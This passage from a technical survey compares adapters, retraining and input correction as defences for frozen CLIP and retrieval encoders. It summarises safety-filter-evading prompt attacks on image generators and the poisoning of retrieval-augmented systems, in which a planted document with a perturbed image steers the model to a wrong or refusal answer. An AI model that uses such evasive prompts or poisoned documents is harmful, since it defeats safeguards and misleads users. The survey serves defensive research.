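The module consists of two networks that run after the frozen CLIP encoder. The first has six attention layers and reads the whole token sequence. For each token vector z_i, it outputs a vector t_i that is meant to represent the unsafe part. The second network has two ordinary layers and turns t_i into a score s_i between 0 and 1. The module then computes

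z_i − α s_i t_i

where α sets the strength of the correction. Together the networks have 43 million weights, over 400 times as many as a bottleneck adapter of width 64.

The scores show which words the module changes. In "a nude person", "nude" scores 0.99 and "person" 0.62, probably because the encoder has mixed the meaning of "nude" into the vector for "person". "Suit" scores 0.64 in "birthday suit" and 0.05 in "formal suit". A restoration adapter could use similar scores to focus its corrections on the fragments of a misspelt word.

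Qiu and colleagues train the module with α set to 1 but use it with α set to 3. This would be a serious mistake in a restoration adapter. If an attack moves a clean vector c to c + d and the adapter predicts the displacement d perfectly, subtracting d once gives c, but subtracting it three times gives c − 2d, which is twice as far from c as the attacked vector was. Overshooting is less of a problem for removal, which has no single correct embedding to recover.

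### Pairs of toxic and anchor prompts

Qiu and colleagues chose one pair of words for each of seven categories of unsafe content, including "nude" and "dressed", "violent" and "peaceful", and "illegal" and "legal". To make a toxic prompt, they strung together random tokens from CLIP's vocabulary and replaced some of them with words such as "nude". They then swapped each of those words for its partner to get the anchor prompt. This method can produce as many prompt pairs as they want, and training on 320,000 of them took about an hour on one graphics card.

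The first training loss was the squared distance between the module's output for the toxic prompt and the encoder's embedding of the anchor prompt. But random prompts can contain unsafe words that aren't on the list. If such a word, such as "topless", appears in a toxic prompt, it also appears in the anchor prompt, so the loss trains the module to preserve it. With this loss, "topless" scored only 0.031.

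The replacement loss passes the anchor prompt through the module too:

‖g(f(P_toxic)) − g(f(P_anchor))‖²

Here f is the encoder and g is the module. If the module learns to treat "topless" like "nude", it now removes the word from both sides, so the anchor no longer counteracts this. The score for "topless" rose to 0.44. But the module could also bring this loss to zero by giving every prompt the same embedding, so Qiu and colleagues add an identity term on ordinary picture captions, with weight λ = 0.01.

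The next table shows the effect of these choices. The first three columns of results give the percentage reduction in detected unsafe content, each for a different tool that writes prompts to evade safeguards. Caption match is measured on harmless prompts. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

| Training | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Caption match | FID |
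|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | 79.7 | 99.0 | 57.3 | 31.23 | 25.06 |
| New loss, λ = 0 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 27.07 | 29.10 |
| New loss, λ = 0.01 | 90.9 | 99.1 | 85.2 | 31.00 | 24.56 |
| New loss, λ = 0.1 | 79.9 | 99.0 | 48.0 | 31.25 | 24.42 |
| Natural sentences instead of random tokens | 78.7 | 64.2 | 48.4 | 31.23 | 25.08 |

The new loss looks much better than the simple one at λ = 0.01, but it also changes harmless prompts a little more. At λ = 0.1, where the two losses have almost the same caption match, the new loss removes about as much unsafe content on two sets and less on the third. So some of its advantage at λ = 0.01 probably comes from a more aggressive setting rather than from better handling of synonyms.

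Qiu and colleagues found that random tokens worked better than natural sentences written by a language model. This probably doesn't carry over to restoration, because random tokens give no context for guessing what a misspelt word was meant to be.

On I2P, a set of prompts written by people, Embedding Sanitizer removed 75% of the detected unsafe content on average, from 67% for illegal activity to 90% for sexual content. The best of the other methods tested on all seven categories, which gives the generator a list of things to avoid, removed 57%. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, SafeGen, which retrains part of the image generator, did better than Embedding Sanitizer, with 94.5%.

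The module had little effect on images generated from harmless prompts. On captions of ordinary photographs, caption match fell from 31.31 to 31.00, and FID improved slightly, from 25.15 to 24.56. The module also worked with Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 through 1.5 and barely changed the time per picture. These results are encouraging for restoration because they show that a generator can follow corrections to its token sequence without doing much worse on harmless prompts. An adapter trained for one encoder could probably serve several generators that share it.

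Qiu and colleagues measured how well images matched their captions only for harmless prompts, so a picture of an empty field would count as a success for "a nude person". Because they did not test harmless prompts with typos, we cannot calculate a recovery fraction for their module.

They also trained a copy of the text encoder to imitate the encoder and module together, because users of an open model could delete a separate module. Across the three sets of evasive prompts, the copy removed 81% of the unsafe content on average, compared with 92% for the module.

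Several other methods change embeddings for the same purpose. *SteerDiff* (2024) checks a prompt for blacklisted concepts and then transforms its embedding. *Concept Steerers* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an embedding into separately adjustable features. The paper notes that strong adjustments can alter other objects in the picture. *DiSCO* (2026) describes PromptSafe as a method that learns safety embeddings in the text encoder's space.

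### Removing unsafe content without a learned map

Embedding Sanitizer learns its correction from data, but a fixed formula can do part of the same job. In *InGuard* (2026), a team at Alibaba presents a projection called SAGE, which needs no training of its own. It starts from a list of 34 unwanted concepts, including "blood", "corpse" and the names of five cartoon characters. If the columns of C are the embeddings of the relevant concepts, then

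P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

projects a vector onto the directions they span, and I − P removes those directions.

Applying I − P to every token would damage harmless words, so SAGE first looks for the words responsible. It replaces each word token in turn, encodes the prompt again and measures how much of the averaged embedding lies outside the concept directions. If replacing "corpse" leaves more outside than replacing the other words does, "corpse" gets a stronger correction. The corrected vector is

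(1 − γ) p + γ (I − P) Q p

where p is the original token vector and γ, between 0 and 1, is the strength. Q projects onto the span of the embeddings from the prompts with one token replaced, which is meant to keep the result consistent with its context.

This avoids training a map but adds computation for each prompt. A prompt with 50 word tokens needs 50 extra encodings, and some of the encoders in these tests have 7 or 8 billion weights. The surrounding system still uses a trained classifier to decide which prompts SAGE should change and which concepts to remove. The team also chose separate settings for each generator.

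The table compares SAGE with SAFREE, an earlier projection that either corrects a token fully or leaves it alone. "Made safe" is the percentage of unsafe pictures that became safe, among prompts the classifier flagged. "Disturbed" is how often the method changed a picture's meaning when both the prompt and the original picture were safe.

| Generator | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, SAGE | Disturbed, SAFREE | Disturbed, SAGE |
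|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The full InGuard system reaches safety rates of about 98 to 99%, but it also blocks some prompts and stops generating some images midway, so those rates don't measure the effect of the projection alone. The team says that "made safe" measures whether the risk was removed, not whether the rest of the request was preserved.

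Removing listed concepts therefore does not always require a learned map. It is unclear whether a learned map works better, because nobody has compared SAGE with Embedding Sanitizer on the same generator and prompts. *PurifyGen* (2025) describes another training-free method, which is also meant to preserve the prompt's intent.

The case for a learned map is stronger for restoration. An operator can list "blood" and "corpse" in advance, but the displacement caused by a typo depends on the word and on how the tokeniser splits it. The damage from rewording lies in the same directions as a caption's meaning, so projecting those directions away would remove the meaning along with the damage.

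### DSPrompt and corrupted documents

In search, the closest thing to a repair adapter comes from *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies systems that retrieve documents, each a picture with a text, and pass them to a model that answers the user's question. An attacker leaves the query unchanged but adds a document whose picture contains a barely visible perturbation, which moves its embedding close to those of likely queries. The document's text then pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

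DSPrompt adds trained vectors to every layer of the text and image encoders in a frozen CLIP-type retriever. The vectors sit just after the start marker, take part in that layer's attention and are dropped before the next layer. Each layer in the bottom third of an encoder gets one vector, each in the middle third gets two, and each in the top third gets four. So a 12-layer encoder of width 768 gets 28 vectors, or about 21,500 weights.

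Training uses 5,000 queries. At every training step, an attack on the current retriever creates two new corrupted documents per query. It picks the most effective text from a set of templates, then perturbs the picture in 20 small steps. A contrastive loss pulls the query towards a genuine document and away from the corrupted ones, and an identity term keeps the embeddings of clean queries and documents near their original values.

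Liu and colleagues report how often the system's answers matched its answers without corrupted documents. The recovery fractions below count the answers without corrupted documents as 100%. "Similarity kept" compares the top three documents with those the original retriever found, based on how similar the original encoder rates them to the query.

| Attack and dataset | Corrupted document first, before | Corrupted document first, after | Answers matching, before | Answers matching, after | Recovery fraction | Similarity kept |
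|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 82.3% | 6.7% | 17.7% | 93.2% | 0.92 | 98.8% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 71.4% | 4.4% | 39.8% | 95.4% | 0.92 | 99.2% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, WebQA | 73.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% | 80.2% | 0.77 | 69.5% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, InfoSeek | 100% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0.57 | 92.9% |

Only PoisonedEye resembles the attack used in training, so the protection carries over to different kinds of attack, though less completely. On WebQA, the low similarity suggests that the retriever also demoted many relevant documents. The corrupted documents came from the original attacks' procedures, which did not optimise them against the trained vectors.

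These large recoveries in the system's answers don't establish that DSPrompt restores the meaning of a perturbed picture. The loss only pushes corrupted documents away from the query. The training texts also contain signs of an attack, such as an instruction to answer "Sorry, I don't know", and the PoisonedEye texts used in testing contain a similar answer, so the vectors may work partly by helping the retriever recognise such texts. A direct test of restoration would compare a perturbed picture's embedding with its embedding before the attack, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

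The position of the vectors made only a modest difference. In a shorter training run on Places365, corrupted documents ranked first for 67% of queries without a defence. This fell to 17% with vectors only in the bottom third of the layers, 12% with vectors only in the top third and 15% with vectors in every layer. Vectors in the top third gave the most protection but kept the least similarity, 97.3% compared with 99.3% for vectors in every layer.

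Queries took an average of 6.7 seconds with DSPrompt and 3.6 without it, including answer generation. Freezing the original weights reduces the training needed, but the operator must still encode all the stored documents again because the trained vectors change the embeddings of clean documents too.

Adding an instruction to the query can sometimes help without any trained vectors. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) tested Qwen3 embedding models on collections containing irrelevant conversational text. Even when such text made up 1% of the collection, it reached the top ranks and substantially lowered search quality. Adding an instruction largely restored it. This is a much easier problem than DSPrompt's because nobody had optimised the documents to deceive the retriever.

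### Altered queries

None of these search results covers what to do when a user mistypes a query. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines how misspellings, changes of case and paraphrases affect CLIP's image rankings, but doesn't train a repair module. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) trains the retriever itself to represent misspelt queries more like clean ones.

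Unlike DSPrompt, a query adapter could leave the document index unchanged. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) also keeps document vectors fixed, but it separately trains the whole query encoder to improve search results. A penalty keeps each query's new embedding close to its original one. This penalty would need to change for typos, because the original embedding of a misspelt query is what needs correcting.

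Researchers could readily test the adapter on the caption searches from Abad Rocamora and colleagues. They would attack the queries in the same way and count how often CLIP, using the adapter, ranks the right picture first.

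## Does an adapter do as well as retraining the encoder?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues have already repaired those caption searches with adversarial fine-tuning, which continues the text encoder's training on attacked prompts. Their results are a baseline for an adapter. Because every weight can change in fine-tuning, the encoder can correct a misspelling in its first layers, before it affects later ones, but it can also lose abilities that a frozen encoder keeps.

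### From pictures to text

Schlarmann and colleagues first developed the method for pictures, retraining CLIP's image encoder, and called it FARE. At every training step, an attack makes tiny changes to a picture's colours, chosen to move its embedding as far as possible. Training then pulls the attacked picture's embedding back towards the original one. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, and took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally.

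With the original encoder, an attack that could change each colour value by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255 cut LLaVA's average score from 76.2 to 2.3. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 33.2 under attack, a recovery fraction of 0.42. Training the encoder against changes of up to 4 steps raised the attacked score only to 36.2 and lowered the clean score from 71.1 to 65.0.

LEAF applies the same objective to text. The only change from the adapter's version is that f_θ(S'), the output of a copy of the encoder being trained, replaces the adapter's output, g(f(S')). This matters most when the original encoder gives two prompts nearly the same embedding. An adapter at the output can't separate them, but a retrained encoder can learn to if the tokeniser gives them different tokens.

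A single graphics card was enough for LEAF's full training.

### What LEAF recovers

The table shows accuracy when an attack can change one character. The attack searched for the most harmful edits to each encoder separately, so the retrained encoder didn't benefit from being tested on edits chosen for the old one.

| Test | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Recovery fraction |
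|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, topics as pictures | 74.4% | 73.9% | 44.7% | 60.1% | 0.52 |
| The same with the hardened image encoder | 78.7% | 78.0% | 44.5% | 63.2% | 0.55 |
| AG-News, topics in words | 54.8% | 53.5% | 17.9% | 34.7% | 0.46 |
| SST-2, classes in words | 60.3% | 58.9% | 3.2% | 24.1% | 0.37 |
| IMDB, classes in words | 54.0% | 51.5% | 24.9% | 44.9% | 0.69 |
| Yelp, classes in words | 59.9% | 56.7% | 29.5% | 47.5% | 0.59 |

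The last three tests have only two classes, and CLIP does little better than guessing on them even without an attack, so the AG-News results are more informative. On AG-News, LEAF recovers about half of the lost accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about one point. With two larger CLIP models, both using hardened image encoders, it recovers 48% and 40% of the lost accuracy. LEAF also does better than the undefended encoders when the attack can change up to five characters, although it was trained only on one-character changes.

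For caption searches, the researchers replaced both CLIP's text and image encoders with hardened versions. CLIP then ranked the right picture first for 45.1% of queries with one changed character, up from 37.3%, and for 40.2% of those with two, up from 30.7%. The recovery fractions are 0.66 and 0.52, and the clean score fell by only 0.4 points.

The largest model in this test did worse. It gained 4.4 points on queries with one changed character but lost 4.7 on clean ones, so the change would help overall only if more than half of the queries were attacked. Some of the loss on clean queries probably comes from the image encoder, because making it robust had lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4 points before anyone retrained the text encoder.

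In image generation, the gains are smaller. This table gives the caption match for MS-COCO captions, a standard set of picture descriptions.

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | Recovery fraction | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | – | 31.9 | 31.8 | – |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 0.11 | 28.3 | 29.4 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 0.27 | 24.7 | 27.1 | 0.34 |
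| 3 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 0.26 | 21.5 | 24.7 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 0.20 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 0.26 |

With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one changed character, LEAF loses slightly more on clean captions than it gains on attacked ones. On another set of captions, Flickr30k, the attacked score fell from 30.7 to 30.4. LEAF does better on a measure that compares the generated pictures with the original MS-COCO photographs instead of the captions. On that measure, the recovery fraction with one changed character was 0.33.

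The embeddings improved much more than the pictures did. With one character changed, the similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings rose from 0.56 to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which closes 70% of the gap to a perfect match. The pictures improved less, probably in part because LEAF's loss uses a single vector per prompt, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the whole token sequence. Retraining still partly improves the outputs left out of the loss, because all positions share the retrained layers. An adapter trained directly on the token sequence might improve the pictures more than LEAF does, if it can handle the shifted positions.

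### Retraining only the query encoder

Search engines often use one encoder for queries and another for documents. In *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*, Campos, Zhai and Magnani (2023) retrained only the query encoder, leaving the document encoder and the stored index unchanged. Their method, CAPOT, is the closest of the retraining methods to a query adapter, although it can change all the weights of a BERT query encoder.

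CAPOT's main loss pulls a noisy query towards its original and away from another, random query. A second loss, the anchor, keeps the new encoder's embedding of the clean query close to the old encoder's. Without it, ranking accuracy collapsed because the queries drifted away from the fixed document vectors. The anchor serves the same purpose as the identity term in adapter training. A third, minor loss compares the rankings of the old and new encoders.

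The researchers used ten kinds of random noise, including typos, synonyms and paraphrases. They compared CAPOT with retraining both encoders on noisy queries, which also requires a new index. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, CAPOT took one hour on one graphics card, while retraining and indexing together took about 50 hours, half of them for the index.

The next table shows results for queries with typos. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the score is the percentage of queries with a correct passage in the top 20. For MS MARCO, which uses real web searches, each query scores 1/rank of its first correct passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and the table shows the average.

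| Test and method | Clean, before | Clean, after | Typos, before | Typos, after | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, CAPOT | 79.7 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 0.65 |
| Natural Questions, both encoders | 79.7 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 75.6 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA, CAPOT | 79.4 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 76.7 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA, both encoders | 79.4 | 76.2 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 0.09 |
| MS MARCO, CAPOT | 32.4 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 22.7 | 0.37 |
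| MS MARCO, both encoders | 32.4 | 20.7 | 17.0 | 15.0 | −0.13 |

On Natural Questions, CAPOT recovers as much as full retraining but loses more on clean queries. On MS MARCO, it loses 7.0 points on clean queries and gains 5.7 on misspelt ones, so it would help overall only if more than 55% of queries contained typos. Full retraining did even worse there, perhaps because it was badly tuned, since adding noisy copies of queries shouldn't normally lower the clean score by a third.

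CAPOT didn't help with paraphrased queries, even though its training included paraphrases. On Natural Questions, the score for these queries fell from 72.0 to 71.6. Campos and colleagues also tried aligning noisy queries before training the encoders for retrieval. That generally did worse than no alignment, and they suspect that later training erased what the encoders had learned about noise. If so, training for robustness should come last, as it does when an adapter is added to a finished encoder.

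These results are encouraging for query adapters, because CAPOT recovers more than half of the loss on two of the three tests without changing the index. But they also show that keeping embeddings only approximately the same can hurt retrieval on clean queries, since a small drift in a query's embedding may be enough to change which documents rank first.

### Edits to false claims

*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that match claims on social media with existing fact-checks. People often repeat a false claim with typos, in another dialect or with different names. The researchers had GPT-4o write such edits and then check that the same fact-check still applied. They did not search for the edits that would do the most damage.

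They tried several ways to improve a small embedding model. One was to train it on about 71,000 pairs of claims so that edited and original versions would have similar embeddings, which is close to the aim of a repair adapter. Another was to fine-tune it on claims and their matching fact-checks. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form before it went to the encoder. The table shows mean average precision over the top 20 results, which is 1 if the right fact-checks always come first. The clean scores differ because the two tests use different claims.

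| Defence | Typos, clean | Typos, edited | Nigerian Pidgin, clean | Nigerian Pidgin, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Training on pairs of claims | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on fact-checks | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuning on fact-checks and rewriting | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning on fact-checks has a recovery fraction of 1.1 for typos, but it didn't make the encoder less sensitive to them. It improved matching for all claims, though more for clean ones, so the gap between clean and misspelt claims grew from 0.08 to 0.13. A recovery fraction above 1 is a sign that a defence has learned the task, either as well as repairing the damage or instead of it. Training on pairs almost closed the gap for Pidgin but not for typos, while rewriting closed or nearly closed both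 gaps.

Magomere and colleagues also tested the methods on new, unedited claims from fact-checking organisations. Training on pairs raised the score only from 0.525 to 0.539. Fine-tuning on fact-checks reached 0.598, or 0.621 with rewriting added.

Switching to a stronger encoder worked better than any of these repairs. Without extra training, NV-Embed-v2, which is built on a language model with 7 billion weights, scored 0.98 on both clean and misspelt claims and 0.640 on the new claims. An operator who can run it and rebuild the index may need neither an adapter nor adversarial fine-tuning for this kind of edit.

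### Retraining for safety

DES, a method from Ahn and Jung's (2025) *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, takes 90 seconds to retrain the text encoder to block unsafe pictures. For each unsafe prompt in the training set, DES finds the safe prompt with the *least* similar embedding, subtracts a multiple of the "nudity" embedding from the safe prompt's embedding, and moves the unsafe prompt's embedding towards the result. Other losses keep the embeddings of safe prompts where they were and move the "nudity" embedding to that of an empty prompt.

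The target has almost nothing to do with the request. In one example, an attacked prompt produced a painting of a fox. That is acceptable for safety but would be useless for restoration. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DES reduced the rate at which four sets of evasive prompts produced nudity from 78.0% to 0.5%, while the caption match on harmless prompts fell from 26.5 to 25.5. On FLUX.1, DES reduced the attack success rate from 56.4% to about 9%.

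*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe anchor that keeps more of the request. A language model wrote the pairs, such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". A discriminator learns to tell the token vectors of unsafe prompts from those of the anchors, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second loss keeps the anchors near their original embeddings. Training uses 250 pairs and takes 5 seconds.

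A simple bound explains why this should work. Let R_unsafe be the chance that an unsafe prompt leads to a picture with the forbidden content, and R_anchor the same chance for an anchor. Suppose a classifier tries to separate the two kinds of prompt by their embeddings, and let D be the largest difference any permitted classifier can achieve between the shares of the two groups that it flags. Then

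R_unsafe ≤ R_anchor + D

This holds because the generator is frozen and sees only the embeddings. If no classifier can separate the two groups, D is zero and unsafe prompts are, on average, no more dangerous than anchors. But the bound covers only the average, and an attacker looks for exceptional prompts. Neither the bound nor TEA's loss requires each unsafe prompt to end up near its own anchor, so the picture may no longer contain a garden.

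Farashah and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts. Attack success is averaged over three sets of evasive prompts. FID appears to measure how much the pictures differ from the original generator's, since that generator has no FID score.

| Generator and encoder | Attack success | Caption match, harmless | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 92.6% | 31.5 | – |
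| Stable Diffusion 1.4, DES | 1.2% | 30.5 | 14.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA | 1.1% | 30.7 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, original | 42.8% | 32.3 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, DES | 24.9% | 32.1 | 8.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA | 7.5% | 31.1 | 11.0 |

The methods perform almost equally on the older generator. On the newer one, TEA blocks far more attacks but changes harmless pictures more. The encoders retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also reduced attack success when Farashah and colleagues used them in FLUX.1 without further training, so a retrained encoder, like an adapter, can work with several generators.

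### More trainable weights don't guarantee more robustness

An older benchmark gives reason to doubt that retraining all of an encoder's weights makes it at least as robust as adding a small module. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, compared 11 ways of adapting a model that captions pictures and answers questions about them. They trained on clean data, then tested with 87 text corruptions and 96 image corruptions, all random or rule-based.

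On corrupted questions from VQAv2, a question-answering test, full fine-tuning kept 73.7% of its clean score. A single set of adapters, with about 4% as many trainable weights, kept 77.6%. The adapters' clean score was slightly lower, but they answered 50.7% of the corrupted questions correctly, against 49.2% for full fine-tuning. Using separate adapters for each task tripled the number of trainable weights and lowered the share kept to 76.6%. More training data also tended to lower this share.

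However, a model can keep a larger share of its clean score and still be less accurate on corrupted text. On NLVR², a test of visual reasoning, separate adapters kept 90.1% of their clean score and full fine-tuning kept 87.1%. But full fine-tuning scored 3.6 points higher on clean text, so it was right more often on corrupted text, 63.6% against 62.6%. Chen and colleagues found no method that was best on every task. None of the methods trained on pairs of clean and altered text, so the benchmark doesn't show how well either approach can learn to correct for the changes. It is mainly evidence against assuming that training more weights makes a model more robust.

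### What the operator gains and gives up

The practical differences are easier to establish. The figures below are for a 12-layer CLIP text encoder with 768-dimensional vectors, adapters with a bottleneck of 64, and four bytes per weight.

| | Adapter after the encoder | Adapters between the layers | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | 99,000 | 2.4 million | about 124 million |
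| Storage | 0.4 MB | 10 MB | about 500 MB |
| Needs the encoder's weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can correct early layers | No | Yes | Yes |
| To undo | Remove the adapter | Remove the adapters | Reload the old encoder |

Storage matters mostly to an operator who wants many versions of an encoder. Campos and colleagues suggest running several query encoders, each tuned to a different kind of noise, over one index. With adapters, ten versions would take a few megabytes instead of several gigabytes.

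An adapter saves little training compute unless the defender prepares the attacked embeddings in advance. Freezing the encoder avoids the backward pass through it, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. That is about 2% of the total when training also runs LEAF's search on every prompt.

An operator who keeps the old encoder can undo either retraining or an adapter. However, document vectors produced with the retrained encoder or the adapter are of little use once the operator goes back to the old encoder. Applying either repair only to queries avoids this problem.

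In an open image generator, a retrained encoder is only slightly harder to remove than an adapter, because users can often download the original encoder and reinstall it. Farashah and colleagues also do not settle whether further training could restore what TEA removed.

Retraining can have unintended side effects. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, they recovered 46% of the words with the LEAF encoder, compared with 34% with the original. They present this as a gain in interpretability, but it could be a drawback for an operator who stores embeddings of private messages.

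### The nearest direct comparisons

LEAF's experiments don't include an adapter trained on the same pairs, so they can't show how much of LEAF's recovery requires updating every weight. Several narrower comparisons address the question, but their results don't all agree.

LoRA came within about a point of full fine-tuning on random typos in the BERTwich experiments. But LoRA sits inside the encoder's layers, so this doesn't show that a module at the output would do as well.

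A module has even outperformed retraining against an attack that searches for changes that fool the model. On news stories attacked by TextFooler, a normally fine-tuned BERT with DiffuseDef scored about 26 points higher than adversarial fine-tuning with FreeLB++. But part of that lead probably comes from DiffuseDef's random noise, which a plain adapter lacks.

Embedding Sanitizer and TEA were both tested for safety on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On evasive prompts from two tools, Embedding Sanitizer removed 85% and 99% of the detected unsafe content, while TEA cut the attack success rate by 99% and 100%. TEA lowered the caption match on harmless prompts by 0.7 points and Embedding Sanitizer by 0.3. The two papers count unsafe pictures differently, and each method has a setting that trades safety against quality, so the two may offer much the same trade-off. When Qiu and colleagues trained a copy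 of the encoder to imitate Embedding Sanitizer, the copy removed less unsafe content than the original module did, even though every weight in the copy could change. This may be because the same weights had to fit both the old behaviour and the correction.

For misspelt prompts, adapters between the layers will probably come closer to LEAF's performance than an adapter at the output, because, like LEAF, they can make corrections early in the encoder.

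## When is correcting, filtering or randomising the input the better defence?

An operator can also defend a frozen encoder without an adapter. Correction rewrites a damaged prompt before the encoder processes it. Unlike an adapter at the encoder's output, a corrector has direct access to the misspelled text. Filtering checks a prompt for unsafe content and refuses or changes the prompt if it finds any. Randomising encodes several noisy copies of a prompt and combines the results.

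### Guessing the word from its context

A spell-checker that ignores context can make a misspelled sentence worse. Sun and Jiang (2019), in *Contextual Text Denoising with Masked Language Models*, give the example "there is a fat dack swimming in the leake". A commercial spell-checker changed "dack" to "sack" instead of "duck", and "leake" to "leak" instead of "lake".

Their own method uses BERT without further training. It hides each word of the sentence in turn and has BERT predict what could stand there. The right word may have more or fewer tokens than the misspelling, so the method tries one to four hidden tokens. It also appends the original noisy sentence, because the misspelling is a clue to the right word. This gives 3,068 candidates, and the method picks the one with the smallest edit distance to the word in the prompt.

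Sun and Jiang tested this on SNLI with a classifier they had trained on clean text. They altered a fifth of the words, using either random edits or real misspellings collected from edit histories. The table shows accuracy, with recovery fractions in brackets.

| Correction | Clean | Random edits | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Spell-checker | 84.0% | 63.0% (−1.33) | 68.0% (−0.60) |
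| BERT | 83.0% | 81.0% (0.67) | 77.0% (0.30) |

The method loses one point on clean text because of its selection rule. It keeps a correctly spelled word only if BERT lists it as a candidate, and otherwise replaces it with the most similar word on the list. Names are the main problem, and for a test built from news sentences the researchers had to enlarge the list to about 10,000 candidates. The method would probably also replace an obscure artist's name in an image prompt.

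The method also takes a lot of computation. A ten-word prompt needs 40 masked sentences, each run through the larger version of BERT. The four sentences for one word can run in parallel, but the method has to process the words one at a time, because each correction changes the context for the next.

### One code for many misspellings

None of this guarantees robustness against an attacker who searches for the misspelling that the corrector handles worst. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) get a guarantee by replacing words with shared codes instead of trying to recover the right word. They sort the 100,000 most common English words into groups with similar spellings and use each group's most frequent word as the code for all its members. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from.

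Their attacker may make one edit inside each word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. "The movie was miserable" has about 432 million possible versions, and an average SST-2 review has around 10^97, too many to test. But the misspellings of a word map to only a few codes, so the researchers can list every coded sentence an attacker could produce and run the classifier on each. For 66% of the SST-2 reviews, the list contains only one coded sentence. They count a review as correctly classified only if the classifier is right on the whole list, which gives the exact accuracy against the worst possible attack of this kind.

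The difficulty is choosing the groups. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt", so all misspellings of both words get the same code only if the two words share it. But then the classifier can't distinguish them. Jones and colleagues look for the grouping with the highest value of

γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Stability is the negative of the average number of codes that a word's misspellings can map to. Fidelity is the negative of the average squared distance between a word's vector and the mean vector of its group, with each word given its own separate direction. Both averages give frequent words more weight. With γ = 0, all words linked by a chain of shared misspellings end up in one group. The paper's balanced version uses γ = 0.3.

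The next table gives average accuracy on six GLUE tasks. For the first three rows, the attack was a limited search, so the true worst-case accuracy is lower than shown.

| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Training on random typos | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| Trained typo-corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Codes, γ = 0 | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Codes, γ = 0.3 | 76.1% | 71.3% |

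The balanced codes have a recovery fraction of at least 0.81 against an attack that can change every word. But they lower accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points, so they raise overall accuracy only if at least about one text in seven is adversarial. The share may be that high in spam, but it is unlikely to be in product reviews.

Jones and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the coded text, so their encoder was not frozen, but part of the guarantee would carry over to a frozen one. If every permitted misspelling of a prompt leads to the same coded sentence, the encoder gets the same input each time and must return the same embedding. But that embedding represents the coded sentence, not the clean prompt. In an example from a later paper, the codes turn the "host" of a quiz show into its "heart" and a "minor" heart attack into a "mother" heart attack. A classifier trained on such text can learn to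 handle these changes, but an image generator would draw the wrong thing, and a search index would need new document vectors.

### Choosing among a few likely words

Nguyen and Chen (2023) give that example in *FiRo*. They wanted a corrector that works with an unchanged model. FiRo also restricts the possible outputs. For each word in the prompt, it considers only the vocabulary words within one edit, always fewer than 100 out of 100,000, and uses the context to choose among them.

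FiRo represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and the average of the letters between, so swapping two inner letters changes nothing. If h_i is the vector for word i, the vector with context is

α h_i + ½(1 − α)(h_{i−1} + h_{i+1})

where training sets α. Only the two neighbouring words contribute. An attention layer would take in the whole sentence, but then an attacker could change the correction of one word by misspelling another far away. Replacing the formula with attention did make FiRo less robust.

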